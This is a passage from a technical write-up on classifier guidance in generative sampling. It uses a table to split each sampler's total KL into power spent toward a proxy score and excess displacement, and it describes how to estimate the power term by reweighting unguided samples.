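
| $w$ | Sampler | Total KL | Power toward the proxy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exact | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0 |
| 1 | one particle | 8.34 | 6.29 | 2.05 |
| 2.25 | exact | 4.99 | 4.99 | 0 |
| 2.25 | one particle | 13.25 | 4.27 | 8.98 |

At $w = 1$ the faulty sampler applies about twice the intended power, as much as exact tilting at $w = 4.5$. When the scale rises to 2.25, its total KL increases by 4.9 bits but its power toward the proxy falls by 2. The sampler is overshooting the target and losing variety, but someone who measured only KL would conclude that it was optimizing harder.

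The split gives a better basis for comparing guidance with best-of-$n$ or reinforcement learning, because we can compare methods by the proxy scores they reach and list their other changes separately. Excess displacement may be harmless if it affects only features that nobody cares about, but it can also cause all the harm. This happens when a perfect proxy gives every valid output the same score and the sampler still leaves the region of valid outputs.

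For a real model, the power term is hard to estimate at high scales. One way to estimate it is to reweight a pool of unguided samples by $e^{wr}$ until their average proxy matches that of the guided samples, then compute the KL of the weights. A pool of 8,192 samples can't represent more than 13 bits, and the estimate becomes unreliable well before that, when a few samples have most of the total weight. Where the estimate is reliable, a developer can add both terms to the calibration sweep. If the true objective falls while the power stays level and the excess grows, the sampler is the more likely cause. If it falls while the excess stays near zero, a better sampler won't help, and the developer needs a better proxy or a lower scale.
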